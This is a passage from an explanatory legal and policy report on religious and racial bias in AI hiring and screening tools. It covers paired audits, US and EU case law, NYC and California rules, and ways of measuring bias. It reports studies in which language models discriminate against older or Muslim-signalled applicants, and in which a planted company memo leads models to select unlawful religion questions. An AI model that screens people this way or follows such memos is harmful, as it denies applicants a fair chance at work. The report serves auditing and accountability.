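For the strict rule, *d* is 100 points, so the gap is 100 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 55 points. If the model only counted unavailability against an applicant and *d* were 20 points, the gap would be 11 points. A paired audit can measure *d*, which helps to prove causation, but *u* has to come from real applicants or a survey because the auditor invents the applicants in the audit.

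The audit could also include a résumé that gives a secular reason for being unavailable on Saturdays, such as coaching a youth team. If the Sabbath observer scored lower than the coach, that would suggest that religion affected the score in addition to the schedule.

### Acting on a suspected religion

A paired gap is closer to evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact, because it shows that changing the religious signal changed the decision. The leading case on inferred religion is *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015).

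Samantha Elauf, a Muslim, wore a headscarf to an interview at an Abercrombie clothing store in Oklahoma. She did not mention her religion or ask for an exception to the company's dress policy, which banned "caps." The assistant manager who interviewed her thought she was qualified and guessed that she wore the scarf for religious reasons. A district manager decided that the scarf broke the policy and told the assistant manager not to hire her.

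The Supreme Court rejected Abercrombie's argument that it could not be liable without actual knowledge that Elauf needed an accommodation. The Court held that an employer may not reject an applicant to avoid accommodating a religious practice, whether it knows of the practice or merely suspects it. The Court left open whether an employer could be liable if it did not even suspect that the practice was religious.

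If a model infers from a mosque role that an applicant is Muslim and lowers the score for that reason, this resembles what the managers at Abercrombie did. But the auditor has to rule out other explanations for the lower score, such as the secular role on the paired résumé being more relevant to the job.

Even a sound audit proves only an average effect, and a plaintiff usually has to show how the employer treated a particular applicant. In the example of the 2-point penalty, the model rejects 52 of every 100 Muslim applicants. If the signal never helped anyone, the model would have rejected 50 of them anyway, and it rejected only two because of the signal. A randomly chosen rejected Muslim applicant therefore has about a 4% chance of having been rejected because of religion.

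Unlike a human employer, a model can be retested on the plaintiff's own application. An expert could submit it many times with and without the mosque role, using the employer's prompt and the same version of the model. If the application passed 30% of the time with the role and 80% without it, that would be strong evidence that the role lowered this plaintiff's chances. The test would be possible only if the employer or vendor had kept the old version and a court ordered access to it.

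Getting access to information about Workday's bias testing and its customers' applicants could be difficult, because a ruling in *Mobley* limited what the company must disclose about them, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes.

### Can a model have a motive?

Disparate treatment requires intent, and it isn't clear whose intent counts when a model makes the decision.

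One view is that proving discrimination does not require finding hostility in the model. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer violates Title VII if changing an employee's sex would have changed its decision. A paired audit makes nearly the same comparison, but it changes a signal of the trait rather than the trait itself. In 1991, the Court also held that a battery maker discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though it meant to protect their future children. On this view, an employer that lets a model choose applicants has adopted the model's criteria and is responsible if religion is one of them.

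The other view is that a person has to have made the choice. The battery maker wrote its own policy and knew that it singled out women. Under this view, an employer that does not know its model penalizes mosque volunteers has not decided anything because of religion. Workday has offered a somewhat similar defense, telling Sellers' publication that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits."

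Lin's 2024 ruling gives the second view limited support. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, and Lin answered that awareness of an adverse effect is not intent. But the case involved alleged differences in outcomes, not an experiment showing that the tool responded to the protected trait. Such an experiment is better evidence that the trait itself was a factor.

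The employer's position probably weakens once it has seen such an experiment. A company that keeps a Saturday rule despite its effect on Jews may simply want people to work on Saturdays, but it has no similar explanation for using a model after learning that the word "mosque" lowers the score. Lin also allowed Mobley to ask to restore the intent claims if new evidence supports them, and the court has ordered Workday to hand over workforce reports that may show what it knew about disparities. Unfortunately, the risk that such knowledge could be used against them gives companies a reason not to test their models for religious bias.

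### The duty to accommodate

Title VII also requires employers to accommodate an applicant's religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship, and this protection does not depend on comparing groups. For decades, courts accepted very small burdens as undue hardship. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), which also concerned a worker who kept a Saturday Sabbath, the Supreme Court wrote that an employer need not bear more than a trivial cost.

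*Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) raised the standard. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian mail carrier, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering packages for Amazon. The Court held unanimously that an employer must show a substantial burden in the overall context of its business. Coworkers' resentment counts only if it affects the running of the business, and hostility to religion never counts. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Groff should win.

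After *Groff*, an employer with 200 warehouse workers would have trouble arguing that it could never arrange a Saturday swap. But a screener that automatically rejects the applicant prevents any discussion of a swap. And if the form asks only about availability, the employer may never suspect a religious reason, a situation *Abercrombie* left unresolved. Disparate impact could then be the applicant's best claim. A safer design would send applicants who are unavailable on Saturdays to a person, who could describe the schedule and explain how to request an accommodation.

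Asking every applicant about religion would create a different problem, because the question itself may be evidence of discrimination. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether language models choose such questions. It had 18 models prepare for interviews by picking 25 questions from a bank of 200. The study classified 50 of the 200 as unlawful, including 11 about religion. It did not test screening decisions.

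When the prompt contained only a job description, at most 6.6% of the questions any model chose were unlawful. When it included a memo claiming that company policy or an insurer required personal information, the rate exceeded 40% for the worst models. Questions about religious holidays were among the most frequently chosen unlawful questions, perhaps because they sound like ordinary scheduling questions. Newer models usually had lower rates. With the insurance memo, the rate was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4.

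The lawyers who checked the questions agreed with the "unlawful" label only 87% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about whether a question breaks the law by itself or only helps to prove intent.

### Can a fictitious applicant sue?

An invented applicant cannot sue, because there is no real person the employer could have injured. It is harder to say whether the auditor, or a real person acting as a tester, can sue.

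In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about housing, so the lie injured her even though she didn't want an apartment. Title VII gives no equivalent right to information about jobs, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether employment testers can sue. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit dismissed testers' own claims but let the organization that sent them continue its suit. In 2000 the Seventh Circuit let testers sue under Title VII.

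More recent decisions have made these cases harder to bring. In 2021 the Supreme Court emphasized that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, not just a violation of a statute. In 2024 it held that an organization cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose something, which weakens the usual argument that groups that run audits can sue.

Real applicants have a much easier path than testers. In certifying the age collective, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that applicants seeking an order to stop a discriminatory practice must show that it denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply again. They need not show that they would have got the job. A tester who never wanted a job would struggle to show that they intend to apply again. In practice, an audit is therefore useful as evidence in a real applicant's case, where the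 auditor can testify as an expert.

### The 2025 executive order

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and required the attorney general and the EEOC chair to review pending ones.

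In January 2025, the EEOC took down its guidance on disparate impact in AI hiring tools. That September, the Associated Press reported that the agency had told staff in an internal memo to close most remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. The EEOC, which backed Mobley in 2024, thus stopped pursuing the theory his case now depends on. It can still bring cases for disparate treatment and failure to accommodate, and its chair, Andrea Lucas, named religious discrimination as a priority in 2025.

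An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. They first have to file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Once the agency issues a notice of the right to sue, they have 90 days to file suit. But they lose the help of the agency's investigators, who can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins, and that is a serious loss when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

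Limited remedies are another obstacle. A plaintiff who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can recover back pay and get an order changing the practice, but damages for distress and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. State law may offer more, which is one reason Workday contested whether California's law applied.

### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

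The executive order's main argument against disparate impact liability is that it pushes employers to discriminate. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust them by race or religion, which is disparate treatment. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates scored high enough, and the Court held that the city had discriminated against the high scorers.

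Critics also object that almost any useful criterion affects some group more than others, so disparate-impact theory could expose honest employers to expensive litigation. With hundreds of religious groups and few people in most of them, some disparities would appear by chance.

These objections have some merit, but less for religion than for race. Employers seldom record applicants' religion, so they have few numbers to balance and little temptation to set quotas. Plaintiffs must also identify a particular practice, prove causation and overcome a business-necessity defense, which protects employers whose criteria matter to the job. A warehouse that can show it needs everyone on Saturdays can keep requiring Saturday work.

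Supporters of disparate impact liability, like critics of the CFPB's change, argue that intent is difficult to prove. They add that unnecessary barriers do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The remedy is also much cheaper than it used to be, since a company can change a prompt instead of retraining hundreds of managers.

The strongest reason to keep disparate impact claims for religion is that software can reject a Sabbath observer before any person learns why the applicant is unavailable. The applicant may be unable to show a discriminatory motive because there was none, and the employer may never have received a request for accommodation. Without disparate impact, that applicant might have no federal claim, even if the employer could have arranged the schedule at almost no cost.

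## Required bias audits and the missing data on religion: New York City and the European Union

A disparate-impact claim depends on how real applicants fared, and American employers seldom know their applicants' religion. New York City requires employers to audit their automated hiring tools every year, but those audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they do not supply the missing data.

### What New York City requires

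In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer who gives a model's score and a recruiter's opinion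 equal weight apparently needs no audit.

The rule would probably cover a language model that rates résumés if the employer relied mainly on its ratings. It probably would not cover a simple filter that rejects everyone unavailable on Saturdays, because the rule applies only when a computer helps choose the inputs and their weights.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio. In the rule's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

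An impact ratio based on the median can miss disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

#### The groups that count

The auditor must calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law's categories come from the EEO-1, a federal report on the makeup of a company's workforce, which does not cover religion.

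Racial categories are a poor substitute for data on religion. Suppose a tool rejects every Muslim applicant and advances half of everyone else. If 10% of the Asian applicants and none of the white applicants are Muslim, the tool advances 45% of the Asian applicants and 50% of the white ones. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. It would fall below the threshold only if more than a fifth of the Asian applicants were Muslim.

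An auditor could add religion, since the city describes its requirements as a minimum. But the rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the category's size and selection rate. Muslims are about 1% of American adults, so many auditors could omit the ratio for Muslims even if the city required audits to cover religion.

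The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that Local Law 144 also does not require employers to act on audit results, although other discrimination laws may. The department refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a separate law that does cover religion.

### Weak enforcement

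In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

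The department relied mostly on complaints, and many probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Applicants may also lack grounds for a complaint, because a company that publishes no audit may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, and outsiders usually cannot check that decision.

Enforcement may get stricter, but that would not add religion to the audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

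### The federal categories are in doubt

The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule have the same gap. They call for records of how employers' selection methods affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group, but not by religion.

The EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines may not last. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Its main objection, like that of the 2025 executive order, was that liability for effects alone pushes employers to take race into account. The office also argued that employers should only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, which is much easier than showing business necessity. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

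The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The proposal itself does not repeal them, and even a final withdrawal would not change Title VII.

A second proposal could affect New York more directly. The EEOC also voted to propose ending the workforce reports that include the EEO-1, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, gives July 21 as the date of the vote and August 24 as the end of the public comment period.

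Local Law 144 defines its categories as the ones employers must report on the EEO-1. If that requirement disappears, an employer could argue that the city's audits have no categories left to count. The city could solve this by listing the categories in its own law, and could add religion at the same time. It might not need a new law, because under the current one audits "shall include but not be limited to" the federal categories.

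### Disparities that pooling hides

Even for race, an audit can miss large disparities if it combines data from different jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this in about 4.2 million real applications from 3.4 million people, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics.

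The vendor assesses applicants with online games, not language models. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a separate model for each client compares each applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The models recommended about 58% of applicants. The study tested for disparities by race but not by religion.

In the table, a position counts as having adverse impact if the group's selection-rate ratio is below 0.80 and the difference is statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested.

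| Group | Selection rate, all positions together | Ratio, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

With all positions combined, every group passes the four-fifths test. But about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* mistakenly gives these as percentages of applicants.) If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced.

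Some of these disparities could be due to chance, because the test compares each group with the group that had the highest rate in that position, and the highest of several rates is usually partly luck. But chance cannot explain most of the result for Black applicants, because the same test found adverse impact in only 0.8% of positions for Hispanic applicants, a group of similar size.

Pooling could hide religious discrimination in the same way. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 Muslim applicants and 600 of 1,000 others for an accounting job, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.67. For a warehouse job, it advances 160 of 200 Muslims and 640 of 1,000 others. Across both jobs, it advances 67% of Muslims and 62% of everyone else, so it appears to favor Muslims.

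New York City lets employers rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if those companies used the tool to fill different types of position. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately.

That would be harder for religion, because the religious groups are small. The study left out groups with fewer than 30 applicants for a position. The average position drew about 2,400 applications, so if 1% of applicants were Muslim, there would be about 24, too few to test even if all of them disclosed their religion.

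### The same people rejected repeatedly

Bommasani and colleagues also tracked people who applied for several positions. Among those who applied for four, the models rejected 10% every time. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Among those who applied for ten, 4% received no recommendations.

One reason is that the vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several companies. Some employers also shared a model, though few applicants encountered the same one twice. By contrast, when the researchers reanalyzed Kline and colleagues' experiment with human employers and other screening systems, rejections by different companies coincided about as often as chance would predict.

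Repeated rejection may be fair, because some applicants may have been poor candidates for every job they sought. The researchers could not tell whether this was so, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability. But when they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. People rejected from every job they sought might therefore have succeeded by applying more widely.

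*Monocultural Biases*, from September 2026, examines whether language models would have a similar effect. The researchers compared ten open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and one of the candidates appeared in eight versions that varied race, gender and age. They counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

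By that measure, post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate after post-training averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates, but the average shifts toward Black and female candidates came largely from a few models.

"Systemically excluded" is too strong a term. Every comparison has a loser, so if all ten models agreed perfectly, about half of the candidates would count as excluded. The measure shows only that the models agree in rating a candidate below one particular rival, not that nobody would hire that candidate. Most of the increase also came from greater agreement about things other than race, gender and age, probably qualifications. The difference between older and younger candidates is better evidence of bias.

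Neither study tested religion, but shared models could make religious discrimination harder to escape. A Muslim applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply to another company. But if most companies use the same model, and it penalizes volunteering at a mosque, applying elsewhere may not help much.

### Religious discrimination in European law

The European Union has no equivalent of New York's published ratios, but its employment law does cover religion. Directive 2000/78/EC prohibits employment discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a particular religion at "a particular disadvantage." The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

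The Directive sets no four-fifths threshold. National law may allow statistics as evidence, but the words "would put" mean that a claimant does not always need data on past applicants. For example, a rule requiring all employees to work on Saturdays would put Sabbath observers at a disadvantage even if none had applied yet. The Directive's approach avoids much of the small-sample problem but leaves employers less certain about which differences are large enough to matter.

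If a claimant presents facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. A well-designed paired audit of the employer's own screener could be strong evidence for that presumption.

The justification can still be disputed. In 2017, in a case about a Belgian receptionist who wore a headscarf, the EU's Court of Justice held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination but could be indirect discrimination. In 2021 it added that an employer must show a genuine need for such a ban, not just a wish to appear neutral.

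The Directive does not cover lending. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on race or sex in the supply of goods and services, but no equivalent directive exists for religion. A Muslim borrower in Europe therefore depends mainly on national law.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not prescribe a test or require them to publish selection rates by group.

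The duties for high-risk hiring systems begin on December 2, 2027. Bommasani and colleagues give the original date, August 2, 2026, which the 2026 amendments postponed.

Checking for religious bias may require data about religion, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data only if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. Developers also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The European Commission's proposed amendments would extend the exception to companies that use high-risk systems, such as employers and banks.

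The exception permits the use of religious data, but an employer who has never asked applicants about religion will have none to analyze.

### California's 2025 rules

California's approach is closer to Europe's. Its rules on automated employment decisions took effect on October 1, 2025, and apply the state's existing discrimination law, which covers religious creed, to automated systems. Employers remain responsible for discriminatory decisions that an AI system makes or heavily influences, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

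The rules define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait. They also cover screening applicants by schedule, including Saturday availability. If this screening has an adverse impact on a religious group, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the system must let applicants request an accommodation.

California gives employers a reason to conduct a bias audit, though it does not require one. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer who did only what New York's rules require would have tested for racial and gender bias but would have little evidence about religion to show a court.

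### Three ways to fill the gap

Employers could ask applicants their religion, infer it from their names, or avoid the need to know it by using invented applicants.

#### Asking applicants

Employers can collect religious data on a large scale, as they do in Northern Ireland. Because of the region's history of discrimination against Catholics, employers there with more than ten workers must record whether employees and applicants come from the Protestant or the Catholic community. If someone doesn't answer, the employer can often infer the community from other information, such as the person's school.

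That system records only two communities, and employers in most places would need many more categories. Applicants might also reasonably worry that their answers would affect their chances. Keeping the answers from recruiters and the screening model would reduce that risk, but a leak could still expose people to harassment. In the United States, asking the question could also become evidence in a discrimination case.

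Many applicants would probably decline to state their religion. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let the vendor ask. Missing answers distort the result when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a screener advances 400 of 1,000 Muslim applicants and half of everyone else. If 60% of the Muslims who advance disclose their religion but only 40% of those rejected do, the records will show 240 Muslims advanced and 240 rejected. Their selection rate will appear to be 50%, which hides the ten-point gap.

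#### Inferring religion from names

Inferring religion gives every applicant a label, but many labels will be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants are Muslim, and a program identifies 80% of them from their names but also labels 2% of the others as Muslim. It will label 160 Muslims and 196 non-Muslims as Muslim, so more than half of the group will be mislabeled. If the screener advances 40% of Muslims and 50% of others, the measured gap will be about 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.

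A program that infers religion from names also makes systematic errors. It may put Lebanese Christians called Haddad in the Muslim group, and it will leave out converts with majority names. If a language model penalizes Arabic names regardless of religion, the results will look like religious discrimination. If the model penalizes only mosque volunteering, the program will miss some of the people affected.

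Applicants also lose control over whether an employer has a guess about their faith. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information indirectly revealing a sensitive trait can receive the same protection as a direct statement of it, so European employers could not avoid privacy law by guessing. New York City does not allow auditors to use inferred demographic data.

#### Using invented applicants

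A correspondence audit poses almost no privacy risk because the applicants are fictional, and it can include as many applicants from small groups, such as Sikhs, as the test requires. The AI Act's exception for sensitive data applied only where synthetic data would not work, so a European company should probably try a paired audit before asking anyone their religion.

In New York City, auditors can use test data when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and the city doesn't specify how to create the test data. Employers with enough real data must use it to calculate the required ratios, but their auditors could still add a paired test for religion.

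The main drawback of using invented applicants is that they cannot show how many real applicants a barrier such as a Saturday rule affects. An anonymous survey could supply that number without linking anyone's religion to an application. With answers from 200 Sabbath observers, for example, the estimated share who cannot work on Saturdays would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a large disparity, though finding 200 observers would require a large survey or help from religious organizations.
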